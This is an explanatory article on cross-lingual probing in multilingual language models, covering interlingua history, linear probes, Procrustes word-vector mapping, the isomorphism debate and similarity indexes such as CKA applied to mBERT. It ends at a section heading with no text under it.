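# Cross-lingual probing and shared multilingual representations

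## What does it mean for languages to share a representation?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that carries information about the word's grammar, meaning and language. Cross-lingual probing is a family of methods for testing whether this information takes the same form in every language, for example whether the same pattern in the vectors marks plurals in both English and Turkish. In the usual experiment, researchers train a small classifier to recognise plurals from the vectors of English text, then apply it unchanged to Turkish. They also compare the vectors of sentences and their translations, look for a simple map from one language's vectors to another's, or alter the vectors during computation to see how the output changes.

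When such an experiment succeeds, researchers tend to write that the languages "share" a representation, or that the representation is "language-agnostic". These terms cover quite different findings. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) lists earlier reports of language-agnosticity in representations, in grammatical concepts and in circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation). Evidence for one of these may not establish the others.

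### The interlingua in machine translation

The question is older than neural language models. In *Translation*, a Rockefeller Foundation memorandum, Weaver (1949) compared languages to towers built on a common foundation. People shouting from tower to tower can barely hear one another, but those who climb down to the open basement can talk easily. Weaver suggested that a computer might similarly translate Chinese into Arabic by first converting the Chinese into a "universal language" that nobody had yet discovered, then converting that into Arabic. Engineers came to call this kind of language-independent representation of meaning an interlingua.

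An interlingua was appealing partly because it reduces the number of programs needed to translate among many languages. *Machine Translation*, a history of the field (Hutchins, 1995), contrasts it with direct translation, where each program translates from one language into one other. Direct translation among n languages takes n(n−1) programs, while an interlingua takes 2n, one to analyse text in each language and one to generate it. The counts are equal at three languages, and at ten they are 90 and 20. A third design, transfer, gives each language its own abstract representation and converts between them.

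Several groups tried to build an interlingua by hand. Richens (1958), in *Interlingual Machine Translation*, proposed a network of semantic elements, with a dictionary from each input language into the network and another from the network into each output language. In Leningrad, Nikolai Andreev's team designed a complete artificial language with its own morphology and syntax. A group in Grenoble worked from 1960 to 1971 on a system that translated Russian mathematics and physics into French through a "pivot language", though the pivot covered only the logical relations within a sentence and a bilingual component still handled the words. By the mid-1970s the approach was in doubt. Hutchins attributes this partly to the loss of the source sentence's surface form, which would have helped the systems choose words and constructions for the translation.

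*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that current language models develop an interlingua even though nobody designs one into them. Under this hypothesis, a model translates by turning the source sentence into abstract features in its earlier layers and generating the target sentence from those features in its later layers.

### Models, layers and hidden states

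The models in this literature are mostly transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token a vector. Each layer then computes a new vector for each token, drawing on the vectors of the tokens around it. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation, or hidden state, and usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. Researchers often average the representations of a sentence's tokens to get one representation for the whole sentence.

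Multilingual encoders learn by filling in masked words, so each representation can draw on context from both sides. Most of the founding experiments used mBERT (2018) or XLM-R (2019), which each cover about 100 languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) describes mBERT as a 12-layer model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages with a single vocabulary of word pieces. Its input does not mark the language, and no training objective pushes translations together, so any sharing in mBERT is a by-product.

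Current large language models are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. The Qwen3 family, an example from *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), was trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. A decoder has to continue a text in a particular language, so information about that language has to reach its last layers in some form, much as earlier engineers had to deal with the loss of surface forms.

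### Probes, data and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or linear map that researchers train on a model's frozen representations. A linear probe for grammatical number predicts "plural" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$, where $h$ is the representation, $w$ is a direction in the space and $b$ is a constant that sets the boundary's position along that direction. The in-language score comes from training and testing the probe on the same language. Zero-shot probe transfer means applying the probe to another language without retraining. Researchers need both scores to interpret a failed transfer. If an English probe fails on Turkish but a Turkish probe succeeds, the Turkish representations encode number differently from the English ones.

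A property such as grammatical number may occupy only a few directions in a model's representation space. Those directions span a subspace, which is shared if it encodes the property in the same way in several languages.

Probes are trained on labeled data, which must use the same labels in every language being compared. The standard source is Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of treebanks, which are sets of sentences annotated for parts of speech, features such as number and case, and the grammatical relations between words. All the treebanks follow one annotation scheme. Pires and colleagues used UD data in 41 languages. Other experiments need parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Holmström and colleagues used the same 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200 in each of ten languages.

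A successful probe shows that an outsider can extract a property from the representation, which leaves open whether the model makes any use of it. To find out, researchers intervene. Ablation removes part of a representation. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as

$$h' = h - \lambda U U^{\top} h,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, $UU^{\top}h$ is the part of $h$ that lies inside it, and $\lambda = 1$ removes that part completely.

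Activation patching replaces a representation in one run of a model with one from another run. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ran a German model on the German for "The capital of France is" and stored the vectors at the word for France. They then ran the model on the same sentence about another country, replaced the vectors at that country's name with the stored ones, and checked whether "Paris" became more probable. Across 870 such pairs of countries, the capital matching the stored vectors became more probable 98% of the time. The vectors evidently encode which country was named in a form that the model's later computation uses.

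### Four claims

"Shared" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own kind of test.

| Claim | What it asserts | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mappable spaces | A simple map, such as a rotation with a shift, carries one language's representations onto those of their translations | Fit the map on part of a parallel corpus and see whether it finds the translations in the rest |
| Shared directions | The same directions encode the same property in both languages | Zero-shot probe transfer |
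| Indistinguishable languages | The representation does not reveal which language the text is in | Train a probe to identify the language; the claim requires it to fail |
| Shared computation | The model uses the same component for the same job in both languages | Ablate or patch the component and compare the effects |

The map in the first row has to be simple because a flexible enough function can map almost any set of points onto any other. A map is therefore evidence only if its form is restricted and it works on sentences that weren't used to fit it.

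### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that representations had only two entries, x and y, and that English "cat" was at (−1, 0) and "cats" at (1, 0). A probe trained on English would learn the rule "x above 0 means plural". If the French singular was at (−1, 3) and the French plural at (1, 3), the English probe would classify both correctly, so the two languages share a direction for grammatical number. They are still easy to tell apart, because every French point has y = 3 and every English point has y = 0.

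The vertical axis here is a language-identity direction, a direction along which representations differ according to the language of the text. Ablating it moves the French points exactly onto the English ones and leaves only the x value, which is the language-neutral component. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) generalises this picture by constructing a space in which the offsets between languages occupy one subspace and concepts occupy an orthogonal one.

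The same four points look less well aligned when we compare the distances between them. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, a survey by Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), distinguishes weak from strong alignment. Weak alignment requires that a representation's nearest neighbour in the other language be its translation. "Cat" meets this requirement, since the French singular is 3 units away and the French plural about 3.6. Strong alignment also requires that the translation be closer than any other word in the original language. "Cat" fails this test because "cats" is only 2 units away, yet the probe transfers perfectly. The survey explains that a classifier can succeed if the property outweighs the language in some projection of the space. In the example, that projection is the x axis.

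mBERT looks somewhat like this. Pires and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, averaged the difference between the English and the German vector over all pairs, and added that one average to each English vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German vector then belonged to the right translation more than half the time, where guessing would succeed once in 5,000. A constant shift leaves every direction as it was, so the result hints at shared directions as well as a simple map. It is only a hint. A shift can still upset a probe's boundary: with a singular at (4, 0) and a plural at (6, 0), number runs along the same axis as in English, but the English probe labels both points plural.

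**Mappable without shared directions.** Suppose a third language, C, has its singular at (3, −1) and its plural at (3, 1). The English probe labels both as plural and scores 50%. A probe trained on C, with the rule "y above 0", scores 100%, because C encodes number along the y-axis instead of the x-axis. Subtracting 3 from x gives (0, −1) and (0, 1), and a quarter turn clockwise then gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which are the English positions. The English probe then labels both correctly.

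The closest real case involves models that never had a common space. Zhou and colleagues compared models that each learned from a single language, with separate vocabularies and parameters. Matching raw vectors across two such models found the right translation 0.2% of the time. After they fitted one rotation on parallel sentences, the average over 36 language pairs was 88.7%. They tested retrieval and did not use probes, but there is no reason to expect one model's number probe to work on another model's unrotated vectors.

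**Shared directions without a map.** Conversely, a probe can transfer between two languages even when no linear map with a shift carries one onto the other. Suppose English has "cat" at (−1, 0), "cats" at (1, 0), "dog" at (−1, 1) and "dogs" at (1, 1). Language D has the same singulars, but its plurals trade places, with "cats" at (1, 1) and "dogs" at (1, 0). The English number probe still scores 100% on D. But a linear map with a shift keeps parallel lines parallel, and the steps from "cat" to "cats" and from "dog" to "dogs" are parallel in English and cross in D. The least-squares map sends both singulars to (−1, 0.5) and both plurals to (1, 0.5), so it keeps number but loses the difference between cats and dogs. Transfer of a probe for one property is therefore poor evidence about the rest of the space.

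Language D also occupies the same four points as English, so no probe could tell the two languages apart. A language with its singular at (1, 0) and its plural at (−1, 0) would likewise occupy the original pair of English points, but with the two swapped, so the English number probe would be wrong every time. Hämmerl and colleagues call the failure of language identification an even stricter goal than strong alignment. That is fair as a practical ambition, but reaching it would not by itself put translations together.

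If sharing a representation required it to contain no information about the language, current decoder models would not share any. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. Deliberately removing this information is also harder than the two-dimensional picture suggests. Punglia and colleagues projected an estimated language subspace out of four decoder models, and newly trained probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

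### From geometry to computation

We can't tell from the positions of points in a plane whether two languages share computation. Suppose each representation has a third entry, z, that duplicates x, and the model uses x to choose English verb forms and z to choose French ones. The English number probe, which uses only x, still transfers perfectly to French. But ablating x would disrupt English agreement and leave French agreement unchanged, so we can detect the difference only by intervening in both languages.

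The same caution applies to components that are active mainly in one language. According to *CRANE* (2026), many studies assume a neuron that activates selectively for a language is important to that language, but intervening on such neurons does not reliably impair the model's performance in it. One response is distributed alignment search, which looks for directions by their effect on the output.

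Patching can succeed even when two languages share no computation. Zhou and colleagues also took vectors from their English model, rotated them and put them into the German one. The capital that matched the English vectors became more probable in 85% of cases, against about 50% for random vectors. The German model could therefore use English content, even though the two models have no component in common. The experiment establishes that the spaces can be mapped onto each other in a way that affects the output, but shared computation requires a single model in which one component does the same work in both languages.

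Brinton and colleagues looked for shared computation in the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the units that move information between tokens. They estimated how much each head contributes to the model's preference for a correct translation by comparing runs with the right source sentence to runs with a different one, across 56 translation directions among eight languages. The most influential heads also strongly affected the model's ability to produce grammatical text within a single language. This overlap is the right kind of evidence for shared computation, but a head can take part in two tasks without doing the same thing in each, and the researchers treat no single experiment as decisive.

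*mOthello* (2024), a study of small models trained on moves from the board game Othello in several artificial languages, found that aligned representations did not guarantee cross-lingual transfer, in which training on a task in one language improves performance in another. Different measures of sharing can also give different results. Holmström and colleagues applied four of them to 21 decoder models. One measure grouped the multilingual XGLM models with OPT, a family trained mainly on English, while another put XGLM-4.5B level with the multilingual BLOOM-7.1B.

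For a model to have an interlingua in the engineers' sense, several of the claims must hold together. The same directions must encode meaning in every language, those directions must not encode which language the text is in, and the model must generate its output from them. The rest of the representation could still record which language to write in.

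## Can one language's word vectors be mapped onto another's?

Before multilingual encoders, researchers trained separate word vectors for each language and looked for a map from one language's vectors to another's. Their methods are still a standard way to compare representations. They disagreed about why some maps fail, and the same disagreement applies to most later comparisons of languages.

These older vectors are static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and loans. The skip-gram method, for example, learns vectors by using them to predict the words around a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "lake" and "river", end up close together. The predictions depend only on dot products, so they would stay the same if all the vectors were rotated together. Even if English words were related to one another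 exactly as their Spanish translations are, nothing would make separate training runs give them the same coordinates.

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the English and Spanish vectors for some numbers and animals and found that the two layouts looked alike after a rotation. They then used the 5,000 most frequent English words and their Spanish translations to fit a matrix W that maps each English vector close to the vector of its translation, and tested it on the next 1,000 words. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and chose the Spanish word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

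With vectors trained on billions of words of news, the first candidate was correct for 53% of the words from English to Spanish, and the correct word was among the first five for 75%. Many of the errors were close in meaning. From Spanish to English, for example, the top three candidates for "imperio" (empire) were "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny". From English to Vietnamese, the figures were only 10% and 30%. The researchers attributed this partly to the many synonyms in Vietnamese, since they counted only an exact match as correct.

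### Fitting a rotation

Mikolov and colleagues allowed W to be any matrix. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) reports that later work got better translations by requiring W to be orthogonal, meaning $W^{\top}W = I$. An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all distances and angles. Finding the best orthogonal matrix is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

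Let each row of X be the vector of a source word and the same row of Y the vector of its translation. The aim is to minimise the squared Frobenius norm of $XW - Y$, which is the sum of its squared entries:

$$\|XW-Y\|_F^2=\|XW\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^{\top}X^{\top}Y).$$

An orthogonal W does not change lengths, so the first term equals $\|X\|_F^2$ and only the last term depends on W. The task is therefore to make the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes $X^{\top}Y$ as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i \ge 0$. Then

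$$\mathrm{tr}(W^{\top}U\Sigma V^{\top})=\mathrm{tr}(V^{\top}W^{\top}U\,\Sigma)=\sum_i \sigma_i z_{ii},\qquad Z=V^{\top}W^{\top}U.$$

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, which gives $W = UV^{\top}$.

Suppose that "cat" is at (2, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), while French "chat" is at (0, 2) and "chien" at (−3, 0). Then

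$$X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\-3&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

U is the identity here, so W equals the last matrix, which rotates vectors a quarter turn anticlockwise. W maps "cat" exactly onto "chat". It maps "dog" to (−1, 0), which is in the same direction as "chien" but two units short of it.

An unrestricted matrix can fit both pairs perfectly by tripling lengths along one axis as well as rotating. Suppose a third pair, not used in the fitting, has "horse" at (1, 1) and "cheval" at (−1, 1). The rotation maps "horse" onto "cheval". The unrestricted matrix maps it to (−3, 1), which is closer to "chien" than to "cheval", because it applies the stretch that fitted one training pair to the whole space. I chose these numbers to favour the rotation, but real data can behave the same way.

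Zhou and colleagues mapped between independently trained language models for 36 language pairs. A linear map with a shift came closer to the target vectors than a rotation did for every pair, but the rotation found more of the correct translations.

### Hubs

Even with a good map, choosing the nearest neighbour as the translation produces avoidable errors. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others, so their words are wrongly chosen as translations of many unrelated words.

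Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the score of any word that is close to everything:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(xW,y)-r_T(xW)-r_S(y).$$

Here $r_T(xW)$ is the average cosine between the mapped source word and its ten nearest target words, and $r_S(y)$ is the average cosine between the target word and its ten nearest mapped source words. Suppose a mapped word has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with its true translation, and that the averages are 0.60 for the hub, 0.40 for the translation and 0.50 for the mapped word. The hub scores 1.40 − 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.30 and the translation scores 1.30 − 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.40, so CSLS picks the translation. With the same Procrustes map, the correction raised English-to-French accuracy from 74.9% to 81.1%. Even with this correction, researchers fit W by squared error but translate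 by a different rule, a mismatch that *Loss in Translation* (2018) aims to remove.

### Mapping without a dictionary

Conneau and colleagues also showed that the map can be learned without a dictionary. Their method, MUSE, first trains W against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish mapped source vectors from real target vectors, while W is adjusted to make it fail. If this works, the two sets of vectors roughly coincide. MUSE then collects pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours under CSLS and uses them as a dictionary to compute the Procrustes solution.

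The table gives the percentage of 1,500 test words for which the first candidate, out of 200,000, was correct. Both columns use CSLS.

| English to | Procrustes with a dictionary of 5,000 words | MUSE without a dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 |

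*Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Resource Languages* (2024) describes VecMap, a method by Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre that starts by computing how similar each word is to the other words of its own language. A rotation doesn't change these similarities, so comparing them across languages gives a rough initial dictionary. VecMap then alternates between fitting an orthogonal map to the current dictionary and using the mapped vectors to build a better one, a procedure called self-learning. It randomly ignores some of the similarities in each round, which helps it recover from a poor initial dictionary.

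VecMap can also start from a real dictionary. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) tested this version by mean reciprocal rank. Each word scores 1 if its correct translation ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. The average was 0.757 from English to Spanish and 0.466 from English to Basque.

### The isomorphism assumption

All these methods assume that the two spaces are approximately isomorphic, meaning they have roughly the same shape. The strictest version of this assumption is that one orthogonal $W$ satisfies $x_iW = y_i$ for every translation pair. Then $YY^{\top} = XWW^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$, so any two words have the same dot product as their translations. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) proves the converse, that if two sets of vectors have the same similarities, a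 distance-preserving linear map connects them. Two spaces can share analogies, such as "king" being to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", and still may not be connected by any linear map.

In practice, researchers assume only an approximate match, and how close it must be depends on the method. An unrestricted matrix can stretch one space to fit the other, but a rotation preserves distances, so it works only if the distances in the two spaces already roughly agree. Without a dictionary, the requirements are stricter because researchers must pair the words using the shapes of the spaces alone. For example, four words at the corners of a square can be laid over a matching square of their translations in eight ways, only one of which is correct.

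### Distant languages and different texts

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the assumption with graphs that link each word to its nearest neighbours. If the spaces had exactly the same shape, the graph for a set of English words would match the graph for their translations link for link. The graphs for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations did not match, and for Spanish only one in ten random samples of nouns matched. A single displaced neighbour is enough to fail this test, so a failure rules out an exact match but gives little evidence about an approximate one.

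They therefore introduced a graded measure, eigenvector similarity. For each graph they took the matrix $L = D - A$, where A records which words are linked and D how many links each word has. The eigenvalues of L summarise the graph's overall structure, and the measure compares the largest ones:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\lambda_{1i}-\lambda_{2i})^2.$$

The value k is the smallest number of eigenvalues that account for 90% of the total, taken from whichever graph needs fewer. Despite the name, a higher Δ means the graphs are less similar. The next table lists Δ alongside the accuracy of MUSE and of a Procrustes map whose dictionary consisted only of the words spelled identically in both languages.

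| English to | MUSE (%) | Identical spellings (%) | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

Across these pairs and Estonian–Finnish, the correlation between Δ and MUSE's accuracy had a magnitude of 0.89, but this is based on only eight data points, three of them with accuracy near zero. Useful maps exist even where MUSE scored near zero, since identically spelled words were enough to find them from the same vectors. MUSE itself did as well on Greek, Estonian and Finnish as on Turkish in about one run in ten. Much of the collapse in accuracy therefore comes from the adversarial search. Accuracy with identical spellings also tends to fall as Δ rises, which is more reliable evidence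 against the assumption.

MUSE could fail between similar languages too. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish vectors, each on 1.1 million sentences from parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia or medical texts. Accuracy was close to zero when the two languages' texts came from different domains, and zero when they used skip-gram for English and a related algorithm, CBOW, for Spanish. Conneau and colleagues had seen a smaller effect with English and Italian, where changing both the corpus and the algorithm raised accuracy by 18.8 points. They attributed only about two of those points to the algorithm and the rest to the switch to Wikipedia.

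Some of the mismatch seems to lie in fine detail. When Søgaard and colleagues cut the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40, accuracy rose to 15.3% for Finnish but fell to 50.3% for Spanish. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) also found that Δ falls with fewer dimensions.

Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, measured the mismatch by the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. For each orthogonal alignment of the two spaces, take the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour in the other space. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest such value across all orthogonal alignments. Computing it requires no dictionary, but a single outlying word can determine the result. Like Søgaard and colleagues, they attributed the mismatch largely to typological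 differences between languages.

### Too little text?

Vulić and colleagues replied that languages unlike English also tend to have less text, so earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of language differences from the effect of having less text. They trained Spanish, Arabic and Japanese vectors on samples of Wikipedia ranging from 10,000 to 15 million sentences, then mapped them to English vectors trained on the full English Wikipedia. Translation accuracy and the similarity in shape between the two sets of vectors both improved with more text, and also with longer training on the same text.

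In their most convincing test, they mapped English vectors trained on a small sample to English vectors trained on the full corpus, so each word's correct "translation" was itself. The map was perfect for frequent words only once the sample reached a million sentences, and for rare words only at five million. Many languages have smaller Wikipedias than that. Because both sets of vectors were English, differences in language structure can't explain the failures on smaller samples.

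They then compared Spanish with languages spoken in the same regions. They matched the amount of text and the topics, and finally reduced inflected words to their dictionary forms. The gap in mean reciprocal rank shrank from 0.291 to 0.129 between Spanish and Basque, and from 0.506 to 0.011 between Spanish and Quechua.

These reductions are less impressive than they look. The Quechua gap closed because the Spanish score fell from 0.572 to 0.037 when the researchers cut the Spanish text to the amount they had for Quechua. This shows that too little text can ruin a map, but not that Quechua would do as well as Spanish if it had more. Removing inflections narrowed the Basque gap because the Spanish score fell from 0.663 to 0.533, while the Basque score fell only slightly. The gap between Bengali and Tamil barely changed, from 0.152 to 0.121. Training conditions clearly account for much of the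 mismatch, and differences between languages probably explain some of the rest, so a failed map on its own is weak evidence that two languages organise meaning differently.

### Concept vectors in large language models

In *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, Peng and Søgaard (2024) applied the same methods to ten language models, including Llama 2. They used linked dictionaries to match 4,397 nouns across English and six other languages by concept, fitted a Procrustes map on 3,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,397. They also computed a "ceiling" by fitting the map on all the pairs, including the test pairs. The table gives the results for Llama2-13B, using the vector at each word's last token.

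| Language | No map (%) | Map tested on new words (%) | Ceiling (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 30.8 | 32.0 | 98.5 |
| Romanian | 21.1 | 14.6 | 96.1 |
| Basque | 13.7 | 5.7 | 97.0 |
| Finnish | 9.5 | 3.9 | 93.7 |
| Japanese | 24.2 | 6.4 | 98.1 |
| Thai | 0.9 | 0.4 | 90.2 |

Peng and Søgaard read the high ceilings as a sign that the concept spaces are nearly isomorphic, but that conclusion seems too strong. Llama2-13B's vectors have 5,120 entries, more than the number of word pairs. With that many dimensions, an orthogonal map can map any set of perpendicular unit vectors onto any other set of the same size, however they are paired. Real word vectors aren't perpendicular, so the ceiling isn't guaranteed to be high, and for BLOOMZ-7B1 it was only 34.5% in French. Researchers would need to fit the map to deliberately mismatched pairs to show how much of a high ceiling reflects the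 languages.

The poor results on new words are hard to interpret for the same reason. The 3,000 training pairs cover at most 3,000 of the 5,120 dimensions, so they don't determine how the map acts on the rest. Mikolov and colleagues had 5,000 pairs for vectors with a few hundred dimensions. For French, accuracy on new words rose from 15.4% with 1,000 training pairs to 24.8% with 2,000 and 32.0% with 3,000, with no sign of levelling off.

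The scores without a map are easier to interpret because they involve no fitting. Llama2-13B already places 24% of the Japanese nouns nearest to their English translations, although the two languages don't share a script. About 15% of the French nouns are spelled as in English, so some French matches may come from spelling.

The scores also depend on how researchers extract the vectors. When Peng and Søgaard prompted Llama2-13B to summarise each concept in one word and used the resulting vector, the French score without a map rose to 59.3%, but the ceiling fell to 87.5%. With these prompts, abstract nouns aligned better than physical ones in all four model families. Peng and Søgaard traced this to word frequency, since the abstract words were on average more than three times as common in English Wikipedia.

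Researchers still use Procrustes maps with current models. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) rotates a model's representations of other languages onto its English ones to make its factual judgements more consistent. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares maps fitted on full vectors with maps fitted after principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most. With fewer dimensions, the map has fewer parameters to estimate from a small dictionary.

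## Do translations grow more alike from layer to layer?

A multilingual model computes new vectors at every layer, so two languages may have similar vectors at one layer and different ones at another. To check this, researchers run sentences and their translations through the model, take one vector per sentence at each layer, and compute how similar the two sets of vectors are. Two groups did this with mBERT and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured similarity differently.

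### Cosine similarity and retrieval

The simplest measure is the average cosine between each sentence's vector and its translation's. This average is hard to interpret because a model's vectors often cluster in one region, where any two have a high cosine. This property is called anisotropy. For example, the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to both y-values raises it to 0.98, although the points are no closer together. In the English–Finnish models studied in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), the cosine between translations rises quickly between layers 4 and 6 and drops after layer 22, but the cosine between Finnish sentences and random English ones follows the same pattern.

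Retrieval avoids this problem by counting how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. Hubs can still distort the score, which also depends on how many candidate sentences there are and how similar they are to one another.

### Canonical correlation and CKA

Other indexes compare the whole set of vectors in one language with the whole set in the other. Let X and Y be n × d matrices that represent the same n sentences in two languages. Each row is one sentence's vector, minus the mean vector for that language.

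Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each space such that the sentences' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. A variant called SVCCA first keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight in the average to correlations that account for more of the original vectors.

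Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the sentences relate to one another within each language. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of sentences in the first language, and $YY^{\top}$ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, treated as long vectors, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

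A rotation leaves all dot products unchanged, so it has no effect on CKA. Consider the rotated language C from the two-dimensional example, now with a second noun: "cat" is at (3, −1), "cats" at (3, 1), "dog" at (2, −1) and "dogs" at (2, 1). This is the layout of the four English words after a quarter turn and a shift. CKA equals 1, but the English number probe labels all four words plural. (The second noun is necessary because CKA is always 1 when there are only two words.)

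Zhou and colleagues found an example of this in separately trained monolingual models. The models' average CKA on translated sentences was 0.78 at the last layer, but matching their raw vectors almost never found the right translation. A high CKA is therefore evidence that a simple map exists, but only weak evidence that the languages share directions.

The indexes can also give very different values for the same data. Language D, which swaps the positions of the two English plurals, matches English perfectly on number but not at all on the difference between cats and dogs.

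| Index | Changes that leave the score the same | English and D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | Uniform rescaling | 0.67 |
| CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling | 0.94 |
| SVCCA, keeping one direction | Rotation, uniform rescaling | 1.00 |

CCA gives number and noun equal weight, so its score is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. CKA is much higher because the words vary more in number than in noun. SVCCA with one direction drops the noun entirely.

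All four indexes are unaffected by constant shifts because they first subtract each language's mean. In the original example, French differed from English only by a constant shift, so every index would give it a perfect score even though a classifier could tell the two languages apart without error.

### The dispute over mBERT

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, applied PWCCA to mBERT, much as Kudugunta and colleagues had applied SVCCA to a translation system. They used 15,000 examples from XNLI, a multilingual dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They extended the dataset to 28 languages with machine translation. They represented each example by the vector of the special token that begins every mBERT input.

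In mBERT, similarity between languages was highest near the input and fell steadily until the final layer, where it rose again. When Singh and colleagues grouped the languages by their similarity at layer 6, the resulting tree closely resembled the linguists' family tree. Azerbaijani, Turkish, Kazakh and Uzbek ended up together despite their different scripts. They concluded that mBERT divides its space among the languages and has no interlingua. The tree is weak evidence for this, because related languages could still group together even if all the languages were close to one another.

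In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) averaged each sentence's token vectors and measured the similarity between languages with CKA. In versions of mBERT fine-tuned for parsing, part-of-speech tagging or named-entity recognition, the similarity between English and Russian rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined. The model showed the same trend before fine-tuning.

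Muller and colleagues also tested which layers matter for transfer, without using a similarity index. They reset two layers at a time to random values, fine-tuned the model on English, and tested it on English and other languages. For parsing, resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the score by 1 point in English but by an average of 15.8 points in the other languages. Resetting the last two layers lowered the English score by 0.1 points and raised scores in the other languages by 1 point. The lowest layers mattered less for a different kind of English text than for a different language. In a separate comparison, resetting them lowered the score by 0.9 points on English literature and 5.8 points on French. The researchers therefore described mBERT as an encoder that aligns the languages, followed by a predictor that works in much the same way for all of them.

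Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reproduced both patterns on the same kind of data, with 10,000 sentences for each of five language pairs. They applied PWCCA, SVCCA and CKA to each of the two ways of representing a sentence. Only one of the six combinations, PWCCA on the start token, showed the languages separating with depth.

The start token seems a poor choice for representing a sentence. It is the same in every input, and in the lower layers its vector contains little information about the rest of the sentence. Del and Fishel found that in the first five layers, the cosine similarity between start tokens was close to 1 for both translations and random sentence pairs, and retrieving translations with the start token almost always failed. High similarity near the input therefore doesn't show that the model represents the sentences'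 meanings alike. In the later layers, retrieval was still about 30 percentage points more accurate with averaged tokens than with the start token.

They then computed CKA for all 378 pairs of 28 languages. Most pairs were similar in the middle layers of both mBERT and XLM-R, but Hindi and Urdu stood apart from the majority, and Swahili and Thai possibly did too. Even among the similar languages, Estonian grouped with Finnish and Latvian with Lithuanian, so representations can evidently converge across languages and still reflect language families.

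### Comparing neurons one by one

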